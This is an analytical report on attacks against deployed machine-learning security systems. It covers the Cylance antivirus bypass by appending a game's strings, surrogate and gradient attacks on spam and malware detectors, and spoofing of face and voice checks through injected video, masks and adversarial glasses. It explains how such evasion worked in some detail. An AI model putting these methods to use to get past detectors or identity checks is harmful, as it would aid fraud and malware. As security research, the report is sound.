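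Ashkenazy and Zini first turned on Cylance's detailed logs, which showed a score for every file from -1000 (most malicious) to 1000 (most harmless). They then tested Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, with one byte changed. Many antivirus products miss such a file because it no longer matches the original exactly, but Cylance detected it and scored it -852.

They then reverse-engineered the shipped software to learn how it scored files, with help from patents and public talks. They also found that they could run the scoring component separately, which let them test any file and watch how its score was calculated.

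The software turned each file into about 7,000 numbers. Some described the file's structure or its timestamp, and many depended on the strings (pieces of text) inside it. Three tables of weights, or matrices, then reduced these numbers to 256, to another 256, and finally to one:

$$s = \sigma_3\left(C\,\sigma_2\left(B\,\sigma_1(Ax)\right)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the list of 7,000 features, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are the matrices, and each $\sigma$ is a function that maps its input into a fixed range. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the engine considered 4 million features. Ashkenazy and Zini suspected that Cylance had started from a much larger set and kept the 7,000 most useful, which might explain the difference.

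A second mechanism, a list of a few dozen exceptions, could overrule the network. Each exception represented a family of programs that Cylance wanted to allow or block. If a file's features were close enough to an exception's, that exception determined the verdict. Skylight guessed that Cylance had added the list in a hurry to correct mistakes without retraining the whole model.

The researchers considered disguising malware as one of the allowed programs, but they would have had to match thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. The list still gave them a clue, because one entry had the name of a popular online game. If Cylance had later retrained the network to recognize the game as harmless, the network might have learned to treat any string in it as a sign that a file was safe. Strings were also the easiest feature to change.

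The researchers bought the game, extracted the strings from its main program and appended them to the Mimikatz file. They considered this the most naive approach and half expected it to fail, but it raised the file's score from -852 to 999.

The same text worked on all ten programs on the Center for Internet Security's list of top malware for May 2019. Ashkenazy and Zini then collected 384 malicious files from online repositories. According to Vice, about 84% of them passed as harmless, and the average score rose from -920 to 630. When the researchers added the strings several times over, the average rose to 750 and 88.54% of the files (340 of 384) passed. They also ran modified malware on virtual machines protected by Cylance to see whether another part of the product would recognize what the programs were doing, but nothing stopped the programs from running.

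An invented example shows how so much harmless text can hide a malicious program. Suppose a simpler detector adds up its evidence and squeezes the total into the range from -1 to 1 with the function $\tanh$. A malicious file has a total of -1.3. The attacker adds 600 strings from a harmless program, each worth only 0.01:

$$\tanh(-1.3) \approx -0.86, \qquad \tanh(-1.3 + 600 \times 0.01) \approx 0.9998$$

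The malicious code is still in the file and contributes -1.3 to the total, but the strings outweigh it. Any total above about 4 gives a score close to 1, so a near-perfect score does not require a very high total.

Raff and colleagues describe the attack as inserting text that the exception list used. In Skylight's own account, however, the researchers used the list only to work out where to look, and the error was in the main network. Deleting the game from the list would therefore probably not have fixed the problem.

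### What Cylance disputed

Skylight did not warn BlackBerry Cylance before disclosing its finding. Zini told the news site SecurityWeek (*Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus*) that Skylight considered the finding a bypass, not a software vulnerability, and that advance disclosure is less common for bypasses. He added that Skylight had never intended to publish the information needed to use it. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the disclosure completely irresponsible. Skylight named the game and released the strings seven weeks later.

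The company first responded that the researchers might have misconfigured the product. By 21 July BlackBerry Cylance (2019) had confirmed the problem but denied that it was a "universal bypass". It said the technique got past one of several anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*, the company explained that an attacker could manipulate one type of feature to make the model give a wrong result.

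The two sides also reported different success rates. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, gives both in its notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Skylight reported success with approximately 85% of the malicious files tested, while Cylance's internal testing found a rate of 50%. The notice doesn't explain the gap, but Cylance may have used different malware or counted differently. CERT/CC thought the gap made little difference because, at either rate, an attacker would need little effort and would not have to rewrite the malware. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, passed on the warning the next day in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019).

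"Universal" was too strong, since Cylance still detected 44 of Skylight's 384 files. But Cylance's reply understated the problem, because if the technique defeated only one component, the others should have caught some of the malware that Skylight ran on protected machines. Permeh told Vice that the product also used signatures and hand-written rules, but that the AI took precedence. He acknowledged that training might have led the company to overestimate how strongly certain features indicated that a file was good.

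Cylance added checks for tampering to the part of the software that reads a file, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Ashkenazy doubted that the fix could be simple, because the bias towards games existed in response to false alarms about them, and a model without the bias might raise them again.

CERT/CC expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular strings and make similar tricks harder to find. It also thought an attacker could almost certainly still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features. It inferred this from attacks on image recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files limits an attacker more than that of images.

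Cylance told CERT/CC that it had "fully remediated" the vulnerability, but on 7 September Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they could not check this. The statement to CERT/CC may have referred only to the business edition, but home users could not have known that.

### Full access without a gradient

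Skylight's researchers had the Cylance model's matrices on their own computer and could have used them for a gradient attack, calculating which changes would raise a file's score most. Instead, they reasoned about how Cylance's engineers had probably dealt with false alarms and chose a game whose text they could add to malware. This worked at the first attempt. They later used the model's internals to cut the added text from about 5 megabytes to 60 kilobytes, dropping strings that the model didn't recognize, but they didn't use them to search for better text.

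The bypass was therefore an informed trick, even though the researchers had white-box access. They were the kind of expert attacker that Apruzzese and colleagues recommend assuming, and their expertise was in reverse engineering. After they had reverse engineered the software, anyone with the strings could repeat the attack without understanding it.

Raff and colleagues call the bypass a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters. They think a robust model is worth having when customers can take the model apart, an exception that covers Cylance's product. A secret bypass could also have kept working for some time. Permeh said that Cylance retrained its models only about every six months, and users did not have to install the new version.

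Neither Skylight nor CERT/CC reported that criminals had used the bypass. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, a copy of the entry in MITRE's catalogue, lists the case as an exercise. The research demonstration was unusually strong because the researchers defeated the complete product, using an ordinary copy they had bought.

### A copy of Proofpoint's spam filter

Proofpoint's email filter ran on servers, so outsiders couldn't examine its model directly, as Skylight did with Cylance's. In 2019, researchers at Silent Break Security instead collected the scores that Proofpoint wrote into email headers and trained a surrogate model on them. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, they then used what they learned from the surrogate to write malicious emails that the live system did not detect.

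A sender doesn't normally see the headers that a recipient's filter adds. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains that the attack depended on bounce messages, which could include the score when a customer's mail server returned mail sent to a nonexistent address. Proofpoint recommended a setting that rejects such mail earlier, and told customers they could also remove the scores from the headers without making the filter less effective.

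Proofpoint rated the flaw 3.7 out of 10, a low score, for several reasons. The attack copied an older engine that detected only spam, not malware. The exposed number was an interim score that the product did not use directly to block anything. Most customers also had a newer engine that adjusted its scoring continuously and separately for each recipient, so a copy made from old scores would not match it. The company also updated its spam rules every five minutes.

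Proofpoint's objections are reasonable, although it is the company with the most to lose. A better interim score doesn't guarantee that an email will be delivered, and no public description of the case gives a success rate. The argument about frequent updates is weaker, because new rules don't necessarily change what the older model has learned about words. Proofpoint also conceded that the flaw affected every version of its main email product.

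The method is harder to classify than Skylight's because MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634*, the official record of the flaw, mentions only that an attacker can "extract insights" from the copy. If the researchers read the most favourable words from the copy's weights, they carried out a gradient attack on a surrogate, in the same sense as the spammer who reads the weights of a linear filter. If they fed words to the copy and compared the scores, the attack was closer to black-box optimization. Either way, they used a model to find helpful words, whereas Skylight relied on a correct guess about a video game.

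### Kaspersky's attack on its own kind of model

Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky used gradients to attack a neural network similar to the one in their product. They trained the network on about 300 million files, half of them malware, and set its threshold so that one harmless file in 100,000 would cause a false alarm. At that setting, the network detected about 60% of the malware in their test collection.

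The attack resembles projected gradient descent on a picture, except that the clipping step has to keep the file within the rules for program files. The researchers allowed only additions, so that the file would still run. They also required sizes to be plausible and related measurements to agree with one another. The attack repeatedly calculated which permitted change would make the file look more harmless, and applied it.

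The network then missed about 89% of the malicious files it had previously detected. Its detection rate on all the malware would therefore fall from 60% to about 7%. But the researchers altered the list of features describing each file and, for simplicity, did not look for text that would produce each change exactly. They thought this had almost no effect on the result. Even so, the 89% was measured on altered feature lists rather than on working malware tested against a product.

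Changing only the text-based features hid 80% of the files, and changing only the statistics of added sections hid about 73%. CERT/CC lacked this kind of evidence in 2019. Removing the text-based features, as Cylance may have done in part, would not have protected a network like Kaspersky's.

The researchers also looked for a single block of data that would hide any malware it was added to. They averaged all the sections their attack had produced and added the result to every file, but this removed only 17% of detections. Sorting the sections into groups and averaging each group raised this to 25–30%. Skylight's strings did far better against Cylance because they exploited a particular bias in that model. The comparison is slightly unfair, though, because Kaspersky averaged statistics and did not report trying one fixed set of strings on every file.

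In a second experiment, the attacker had no access to the network. Many antivirus products calculate a file's features on the customer's computer and send them to a model in the cloud. An attacker can study the first step and scan files to get verdicts, but never sees the model. Kaspersky trained surrogates with different architectures on files outside the original network's training data, labelled with the verdicts of either the product or the network. Attacks on the surrogates transferred about as well as the direct attack, and sometimes better, though they took more steps. These results were much better than the 33% that Raff and colleagues cite for attackers with imperfect knowledge, probably because the surrogates used exactly the same features as the target.

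Neither training a second network on the first one's scores nor adding random noise to the training data worked as a defence. A third defence runs the network several times with some of its connections randomly switched off, on the theory that altered files will produce less stable scores. It caught half of the altered files but also flagged about 10% of the unaltered malware as altered.

A more promising idea, which the researchers describe without reporting a test, is a monotonic network. Its design guarantees that adding something to a file can never make the file look safer. If $F$ is the malware score, $x$ the file's features and $d$ whatever the attacker adds, then

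$$F(x + d) \ge F(x) \quad \text{for every } d \ge 0$$

Such a model would have stopped Skylight's trick, but it can't treat harmless content as evidence that a file is harmless. Cylance seems to have needed that evidence to avoid flagging the game as malware.

Kaspersky said its product has other layers, including rules, additional models and human analysts for ambiguous cases, so an error by the network would not by itself let malware through. That is plausible, but the company didn't report testing the altered files against the full product. The same limitation applies to the three stand-alone models that Lüders, Gomes and colleagues bypassed in a 2019 contest.

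Researchers carried out all three of the main attacks:

| Target | Access | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylance's product | The model and a score for any file | Informed trick | 340 of 384 malicious files passed |
| Proofpoint's spam engine | Scores in email headers | Surrogate, method used on it unclear | Better scores, no success rate |
| Network similar to Kaspersky's | The full model | Gradient attack | About 89% of detected files missed |
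| Network similar to Kaspersky's | Features and verdicts | Gradient attack on a surrogate | About the same, with more steps |

### Packers and private scanners

Criminals could already hide malware more easily with a packer, which compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small loader that restores it in memory when someone opens the file. Until then, an antivirus product can examine little except the loader and scrambled data. A packer made for hiding malware is also called a crypter, and BleepingComputer describes running malware through one as a common step before distribution. Raff and colleagues argue that these ready-made tools give attackers little reason to compute adversarial examples.

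Emotet began as malware for stealing banking details and became a botnet, a network of infected computers, which its operators used to install other criminals' malware. Intezer's *Emotet Evolves but Code Remains Mostly the Same* attributes its stealth mainly to the heavy use of different packers. The code underneath changed much less. Schick (2020) reports that Emotet also used hashbusting, which gave its files a different hash on every infected system. A hash is an exact fingerprint of a file, so any change to the file produces a new one. Hashbusting defeats tracking malware by its hash, but it's a poor way to fool a learned model. Cylance, for example, still recognized Mimikatz after Skylight changed a byte.

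Criminals could also test in advance whether a disguise worked. Security companies run legal websites where anyone can check a file with many antivirus products at once, but these sites share data about the files (The Hacker News, 2018), so a criminal who tests new malware there may reveal it. Scan4You offered similar checks to hackers for a fee. It covered as many as 40 antivirus products and was probably the largest service of its kind, according to *Judges convict crook of operating Scan4You Counter Antivirus Service* (Paganini, 2018).

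Prosecutors said that Ruslans Bondars, who lived in Latvia, operated the counter antivirus service Scan4You from at least 2009 until 2016. The antivirus company Trend Micro, which had been investigating since 2012, reported in *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* that the service went offline in May 2017 after the FBI had Bondars and another suspect arrested and extradited. A jury convicted Bondars in May 2018 after a five-day trial. The US Department of Justice announced his 14-year prison sentence that September in *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service "Scan4you" Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*.

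Scan4You let criminals test malware against dozens of antivirus products for years without alerting the vendors. This is strong evidence against the argument, sometimes made, that criminals can't run black-box attacks because they can't query the target freely. An automated search for malware that evaded detection would have needed little more than this access and a program that modified the malware between scans.

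Nothing in the published accounts of the case indicates that anyone connected such a program. The US Department of Justice said that Bondars had helped hackers "test and improve" their malware, which could equally describe an algorithm or a person repacking a file and trying again. Doing this by hand may have been enough, since Scan4You's customers could retry as often as they liked.

A scanning service also makes the attacker's intent harder to establish, because a product's verdict doesn't show whether a signature, a hand-written rule or a learned model produced it. An attacker who kept whatever passed the scan could have evaded a neural network without knowing it was there. In 2009, at least, Scan4You's customers probably had to evade mostly signatures.

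### Malware with harmless content added

Security companies have reported several times that criminals were deliberately targeting machine learning. The companies inferred this from the malware itself, without statements from its developers or records of their tests, and had a commercial interest in the subject because they sold detection software. Their reports show that criminals wanted to avoid antivirus products, but are weak evidence that they were targeting machine learning specifically.

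In March 2017 Trend Micro described a new version of Cerber, a ransomware program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. It arrived as a self-extracting archive containing a script, a simple program file and an encrypted file with the malicious code. Such archives look much alike from the outside, and the program file had so few features that a model might not flag it as malicious. Because earlier versions of Cerber could already hide inside a normal process without a separate loader, Trend Micro concluded that the new packaging appeared to be designed to evade machine learning.

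Splitting malware into harmless-looking pieces also hinders ordinary scanners, so the developers may not have been targeting machine learning specifically. The loader checked for the products of seven security companies, including Kaspersky, Norton and Trend Micro, and shut down if it found one. Cylance was not on the list. Several of the listed companies also used machine learning, so the list doesn't settle the question, but the developers were evidently concerned about the major antivirus brands in general. Trend Micro noted that the split malware was fairly easy to detect by other means.

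In early 2020, criminals used a method that seems much more like Skylight's. They put text from news articles about President Trump's impeachment into the descriptive fields of Trickbot, another banking malware. Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020) reports that Emotet files contained text from an article about an interview with Trump before the Super Bowl. Vitali Kremez, a researcher at SentinelLabs, said the developers were adding "goodware" strings to get past machine learning engines that examine files without running them.

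According to BleepingComputer, however, crypters commonly insert harmless text from books or news articles in case security software has it on a list of trusted text. Such a list doesn't require machine learning. By March the criminals had switched to news about the coronavirus. SC Magazine reported that padding malware with news was an old practice and that nobody knew how well it worked.

The choice of text is also evidence against a careful attack on a model. Skylight took its strings from a program that Cylance's engineers had singled out as harmless. The training data for a detector of malicious program files would include plenty of text from games and office software, but probably very little about impeachment. Someone who had studied such a detector would have copied text from ordinary software. Fresh news also makes each batch of files look different from the last. Adding the news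 text was most likely a simple trick, whatever its target.

The most detailed case is the Emotet malware, which returned on 17 July 2020 after five months of inactivity. *Why Emotet's Latest Wave is Harder to Catch than Ever Before* (2020), by the security company Deep Instinct, examined 38,000 samples from roughly the first eleven days. The files fell into 102 templates, probably produced by different settings of the packing software. The loader contained a lot of harmless code that appeared to come from Microsoft libraries, and when the analysts ran one sample, only 16.22% of its code executed. They concluded that the developers had added the unused code to fool AI-based products, and called this an adversarial attack.

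The 16.22% figure would be more convincing if Deep Instinct had compared it with the share for ordinary programs. Its report acknowledges that the harmless code might have come from the Visual C++ runtime, a standard library for Windows software. Build tools often copy such a library into the finished file, including functions that the program never calls, so many ordinary programs would also leave much of their code unused in a single run. Without a comparison, the figure doesn't show whether the harmless code was deliberate padding or a side effect of how the developers built the loader.

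Padding a file can also help criminals evade detection regardless of what the extra data contains, because some scanners skip very large files to save time. TechRadar's *Infamous botnet turns to new file pumping tactic to attack users* reports that Emotet's operators inflated their files to a very large size in a campaign after the period covered here.

Emotet stopped again in October 2020 and returned on 21 December. Deep Instinct's *Emotet Malware 2020* (2021) reports that some of the new samples the analysts checked by hand no longer contained harmless code. The company suggested that the developers kept the techniques that worked and removed or improved the others. If so, the harmless code had not been worth keeping, although Deep Instinct had reported five months earlier that it reduced detection. But the developers had also switched to a different type of program file, so the harmless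 code may have disappeared only because they built the new loader differently.

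## Spoofing of face and voice authentication

A fraudster who fakes a face for an identity check knows that face recognition software will process it, whereas the developers of Emotet may not have known whether a learned model or a list of signatures was scanning their files. Banks, phone makers and government offices use these checks to confirm people's identities, so a fake that passes can lead directly to money. Prosecutors in China and the United States have described two frauds that made money this way.

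### How a biometric check works

A biometric check confirms someone's identity from a physical trait, such as a face or a voice. A camera or microphone captures the trait. A liveness test then checks for signs of a living person rather than a photograph or a recording. It may require the user to blink or nod, or it may shine changing light from the phone's screen and examine how the face reflects it. A matcher then compares the capture with a reference, such as the face the owner stored when setting up the phone or the photo on an identity card.

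Xinmin Weekly (2021) describes a check of this kind in the health code of the Chinese company Tencent, an app that people needed during the pandemic. Users had to pass a light-based liveness test and a face comparison to get a code. By December 2020, the app covered a billion people. Ma Lizhuang, who led the research behind the check, put the recognition rate above 99% when users cooperate with the camera, as they do when making a payment, but that rate is weak evidence of resistance to fraud.

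A matcher usually turns each face into a list of numbers, and its developers train it so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It accepts the user if the similarity between the new list $a$ and the reference list $b$ reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert} \ge t$$

A hypothetical face matcher uses only two numbers per face and a threshold of 0.9. The owner's reference is (0.8, 0.6). Today the owner's face gives (0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.96 and passes. A stranger's face gives (0, 1), which scores 0.6 and fails. Raising the threshold to 0.97 would make the matcher safer against strangers but would also lock out the owner.

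In a presentation attack, the attacker presents a fake, such as a photo, a mask or a recorded voice, to the sensor. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's feed with a prepared video, which the rest of the system treats as live. An attacker can also alter an input so that the matcher identifies one person as another. The alteration can be something a person wears in front of the camera or part of an injected video.

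Injection is possible partly because the stages often run on different machines. *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023) describes a popular design in which a phone takes the pictures and a trusted server verifies them. The server has no direct view of the user, so it has to rely on what the phone sends. According to the paper, earlier research had studied whether the models resist adversarial attacks but had largely neglected the rest of the verification procedure.

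### The Shanghai invoice fraud

The face-authentication fraud with the largest reported sum is a tax case from Shanghai's Hongkou District. Prosecutors announced on their official WeChat account in January 2021 that they had prosecuted two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*. Lan's (2021) report for the state-run Xinhua Daily Telegraph, *“人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, describes the method and quotes one of the suspects.

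The group registered shell companies and used them to issue false tax invoices to clients. Registering a company on the government's platform required a face check. The group's specialist bought high-definition portraits with matching identity details for 30 yuan each, less than $5. He used an app to turn each portrait into a video of the person nodding, blinking and opening their mouth. A modified phone sent this video to the platform in place of the camera's picture. The group also got past the face check in a widely used app for managing electronic business licences.

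The false invoices totaled more than 500 million yuan (about $76.2 million), including tax. The South China Morning Post reports the group's own earnings only as "millions of yuan".

The public accounts, which come from prosecutors and the press, leave some doubt about who did what. The January notice named two people, while Lan mentions several defendants. Yuan (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, reported from a news conference that those involved in breaking the face checks had faced criminal liability for infringing citizens' personal information, a separate offence from issuing false invoices. The prosecutors described this as a new type of case. Since 2019 they had charged 80 people with infringing personal information, an offence that also covers ordinary trading in personal data.

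Eykholt and colleagues describe the videos as the product of a deepfake app and the incident as "more of a brute-force attack". Both descriptions suggest a different method from the one the suspect described, which was animating real portraits with a consumer app and following a prepared routine. Repeated attempts could still have helped. If a liveness test asked for four movements in random order, a single recorded sequence would match once in every 24 attempts on average. Eykholt and colleagues think the targeted app allowed unlimited attempts, but neither Lan nor the prosecutors mention how often the group failed.

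The matcher probably made no mistake in this fraud, because each video showed the person whose identity the group had bought. The liveness test failed by accepting an animated photograph, and the app failed by accepting video that had not come from the camera. Optimization would have added nothing, since the easiest way to match someone's face is to use a picture of it. The method was a trick that relied on knowing how the app obtained its video and which movements it would request.

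Other people could buy the method ready-made. Lan found online groups of 100 to 300 members that traded ways of passing face checks, and one seller offered a modified phone for 1,650 yuan, about $250. One of the larger groups advertised itself as suitable for beginners. Its name translates roughly as "three-colour face pass", which may refer to liveness tests that use coloured light.

The suspects in the invoice case charged between 25 and 300 yuan per job. They said they had defeated checks in payment, finance, security and government apps, and they also registered new accounts to collect new-customer discounts. A manager at a network security company told Lan that employees were paying hackers 30 yuan a month to get past the face check in their employer's attendance app.

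### A wig and forged licences in California

The National Employment Law Project (NELP, 2023) recounts that criminals had used stolen identity data to claim pandemic unemployment benefits in the United States, and that Congress required identity verification for these benefits in December 2020. Overwhelmed state agencies hurriedly adopted new systems. One supplier was ID.me, a little-known company that had won a contract with Florida's agency in June 2020. Its identity check included a selfie.

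Much of the pandemic fraud involved only typing stolen Social Security numbers into forms, but Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey also got past a face check. According to the US Department of Justice's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, he filed at least 180 fraudulent claims with California's Employment Development Department between October 2020 and December 2021. He had collected names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web.

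California used ID.me to verify claimants before processing their claims. Jaklitsch submitted false information to the company, and the state approved dozens of his claims. Bank of America mailed debit cards to addresses he controlled, and he withdrew the benefits from cash machines. He sought more than $7.5 million and caused losses of at least $3.4 million. His sentence of six years and nine months also covers a separate fraud involving pandemic loans to businesses.

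The Justice Department's announcement doesn't explain how Jaklitsch passed the face check. FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* reports that he used fake driving licences and a red wig. It gives the smaller figures known at the time, which were at least 78 claims, roughly 68 of them granted, and about $900,000. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing ID.me Identity Verification*, a copy of the entry in MITRE's catalogue, describes a system that read the licence, tested whether it was authentic and compared it with the selfie.

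The forged licences combined other people's details with photographs, apparently of Jaklitsch in disguise. If so, the liveness test and the matcher both worked correctly, because a living person took the selfie and his face matched the licence. The system failed by accepting a forged document as the reference. Better face matching could have helped only if ID.me also compared each claimant with earlier ones, and the wig may have been a precaution against that.

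After the automated check had missed Jaklitsch, an internal investigation at ID.me identified him as a possible fraudster, and the company referred the case to federal law enforcement. This supports Eykholt and colleagues' argument that defenders should protect the whole system and not only the model, although the company acted too late to save the $3.4 million.

In talking points for state agencies, ID.me showed pictures of masks that it said other claimants had used to try to steal pandemic benefits. It argued that each of these criminals would have succeeded without the selfie step. The company was defending its product and could show only the masks it had caught, so the pictures are evidence that criminals attempted presentation attacks but not of how often the attacks worked.

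### Masks against Face ID

Researchers and journalists have tested fake objects mostly on phones, and an attacker needs to have the phone in hand. Face ID, which Apple introduced with the iPhone X in 2017, takes an infrared picture of the face and measures its shape, so a flat photo should fail. Apple had also trained it on masks made by Hollywood professionals.

Fortune's *A Researcher Says He Fooled Face ID on Apple's iPhone X* (2017), a Reuters report, gives Apple's estimate that a random person has about a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking someone else's phone. The phone requires a passcode after five failed attempts, so a random stranger would have about a five-in-a-million chance in total. Apple's estimate concerns accidental resemblance, so it can't be used to predict how well a mask will work.

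On 10 November 2017, a week after the iPhone X went on sale, the Vietnamese security company Bkav released a video of a mask unlocking the phone. The mask combined 3D-printed parts, a handmade nose and flat printed images, and cost about $150 according to Bkav (2017). Ngo Tuan Anh, the company's vice-president, argued that Apple had trained its model on real faces and complete masks, which left it vulnerable to something half real and half fake.

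Bkav's account implies that a theory of how Apple's model made its decisions guided the attack, but the company offered no direct evidence for that theory. Anh told Reuters that the work had taken about a week and included numerous failures, so trial and error may have contributed as much as the theory.

The test conditions favoured Bkav. The mask appeared to work each time Anh showed it to Reuters, but he declined to register a face and repeat the whole process. He said that adjusting the mask and placing it at the right angle could take up to nine hours. Bkav also confirmed that the phone wouldn't unlock if someone moved it to a different position.

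One objection was that the phone might have learned to accept the mask, because Face ID updates its record of the owner's face over time. Bkav said it had ruled this out by never entering the passcode during the work. On 27 November it presented a second mask, costing about $200, which it said had unlocked the phone immediately after the owner registered his face. If so, that answers the objection. Bkav still described its original experiment as a proof of principle, and it avoided the question of how an attacker would refine a mask with only five attempts.

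Schneier (2017) noted in *Apple FaceID Hacked* that nobody had independently confirmed Bkav's attack, but he had "no doubt it's true" and saw no reason for alarm. His judgement seems sensible. Bkav made its own smartphones and had an interest in embarrassing Apple, but it also demonstrated the mask to reporters. Wired and others had tried and failed to fool Face ID with masks, some of which cost thousands of dollars.

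### A printed head and six face checks

In 2018, the Forbes journalist Thomas Brewster commissioned a 3D-printed copy of his head and tried to unlock five phones with it. TechSpot's *3D printed head fools Android facial recognition* reports the results, including a test of Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login for computers.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| LG G7 ThinQ | Opened immediately; LG later made it harder to unlock |
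| Samsung Galaxy S9 | Opened, with more effort when the faster recognition setting was off |
| Samsung Galaxy Note 8 | Same as the Galaxy S9 |
| OnePlus 6 | Opened immediately |
| iPhone X | Resisted |
| Windows Hello | Resisted |

LG and Samsung had warned users that face recognition was not their safest option, but OnePlus showed no such warning. The iPhone X probably resisted because it measures depth with infrared light and checks whether the user is paying attention. This doesn't refute Bkav's claim, since Bkav had built its masks specifically for the iPhone, while Brewster tried the same head on every phone.

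Making the head was impractical for a thief. Sophos News' *Fake face fools fones* (2018) reports that it cost £300 (then $379) and took several days to produce, after a studio had photographed Brewster with 50 cameras at once. A commercial tool for unlocking iPhones cost $15,000 for 300 uses, or $50 per phone. Sophos compared the head with the full $15,000 and suggested that the police might find it a bargain, but the head cost more than a single use of the tool and didn't open the iPhone.

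### A twin on the telephone

Voice checks also compare a new sample with a stored reference. HSBC introduced one for telephone banking in 2016 and said it measured 100 characteristics of the voice. Customers gave their account details and date of birth, then said "My voice is my password". In a BBC test (2017), the reporter Dan Simmons opened an account and registered his voice, and his non-identical twin, Joe, tried to get in by imitating him.

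HSBC's system rejected Joe Simmons seven times and accepted him on the eighth attempt. He could see balances and recent transactions, and the system offered him the option to move money between accounts, but he couldn't withdraw any. No liveness test would have caught him, because he was a living person speaking in his own voice.

A twin is an unusually good impostor, and one success in eight attempts is too little data for an error rate. The BBC's other finding is more relevant to strangers. One of its researchers deliberately failed the check 20 times in 12 minutes without the bank blocking further attempts. Suppose an impostor has a 10% chance of passing on each attempt, independently of the others. Three attempts would give a 27% chance of at least one success, and twenty would give 88%:

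$$1 - 0.9^{3} \approx 0.27, \qquad 1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

HSBC said it would review the system's sensitivity. It said that twins have similar voiceprints, and that voice checks had significantly reduced fraud and proved more secure than PINs, passwords and memorable phrases. This may well be true of its customers as a whole, but the bank gave no figures. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, recommended adding a second check such as a PIN, which would have stopped Joe Simmons unless he knew his brother's PIN.

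This report excludes frauds in which a criminal uses machine learning to clone a company director's voice and persuade an employee to send money, because the criminal deceives a person rather than a machine learning system. Playing the same cloned voice to a bank's voice check would count. The risk to voice checks was already apparent in 2017, when the start-up Lyrebird told the BBC that it was working on copying a voice from a few minutes of speech. Lyrebird had held back its software partly because of the implications for voice identification.

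### Glasses computed from a photograph

The masks, the printed head and the twin's imitation all worked by resembling the victim. RealAI, a company that grew out of Tsinghua University's AI institute, showed in 2021 that an attacker could match the victim's face in a recognition system without looking like the victim to a person. Its researchers used an algorithm to design a pair of glasses from one photograph of the victim. According to Lan, they unlocked 19 smartphones in 15 minutes while wearing such glasses.

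The researchers also got past the face checks in more than ten finance and government apps. They said that with the victim's identity number and other details, they could open an online bank account in that person's name. Lan doesn't report how many phones and apps the team tried or whether the attack failed on any of them, so the success rate can't be calculated.

In the invented matcher, the stranger's face gave (0, 1) and scored 0.6 against the owner's reference. If a pattern on the glasses changes the numbers to (0.5, 0.87), the score rises to about 0.92, which is above the threshold of 0.9. The optimization searches for the pattern that raises this score most. The wearer is alive and can blink or nod on request, so a liveness test based on movement would not detect the attack.

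Nineteen phones in 15 minutes is about 47 seconds per phone, which leaves little time for a separate search on each. The researchers most likely computed the pattern on a surrogate model and relied on it to transfer to the phones. Zhang Xudong, a senior product manager at RealAI, told Lan that the industry relied on a few very similar face recognition methods. This similarity would make transfer easier.

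The phones unlocked, but this was a research demonstration, not a crime. Zhang said the main way to break face recognition at the time was to target the liveness test with fakes, and that adversarial examples were a growing threat. He worried that a free program for making them could let criminals attack many apps at once.

Criminals in 2021 had little need for a program that computes adversarial glasses. For as little as 25 yuan, they could already buy a face authentication bypass that used the victim's photograph. The glasses would be more useful against a check that reliably detects animated photos and replaced video, because the attacker could wear them and appear on camera in person.

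### From fake objects to replaced video

Face authentication and methods of spoofing it have developed together. In the late 2000s, Bkav reported that it had used printed images to break the face logins on laptops from three manufacturers. Liveness tests were meant to stop such pictures. According to Sophos News, after Google filed a patent for one, researchers defeated it with photos they had edited in a few minutes so that the eyes seemed to blink. The Shanghai group also animated photographs, but supplied the video directly to the app instead of showing it to a camera.

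Injecting video is much cheaper to repeat than printing heads. At the exchange rate in the South China Morning Post's report, one modified phone and one portrait cost about $256, compared with $379 for Brewster's head. For 100 victims, one phone and 100 portraits would cost about $710, while 100 heads would cost $37,900. The comparison is rough because it relies on one seller's advert and one journalist's bill, and the two methods had different targets. An attacker needs to have the victim's phone to unlock it with a printed head, but can use an injected video to pass a remote check as someone they have never met.

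This helps explain why the Shanghai group used injected video. Fraudsters who wanted to register many companies needed a method they could repeat with many identities without any victim present. ID.me's pictures show that some fraudsters also tried masks for remote checks. Neither Lan nor ID.me counted how many attackers used each method.

A defence against fake objects may not stop injection. A depth sensor can reveal that a face is flat, but only if the app receives the sensor's real measurements. Cao Liang, a security expert at the Chinese technology company H3C, therefore recommended that phone makers build in a security module to stop attackers from bypassing or hijacking the camera. Zhang wanted platforms to reject emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone, and more phones to support 3D face recognition. Together, these measures would have made the Shanghai fraud harder, but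 a forged licence like Jaklitsch's would still have passed.

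## Tests on Tesla and Mobileye driver assistance

Driver-assistance software uses cameras to find lanes, road signs and other vehicles. It then warns the driver or does some of the steering and braking, but the driver remains responsible for the car. Anyone can interfere with the cameras from outside the car by changing a sign, the road surface or a picture on a roadside screen.

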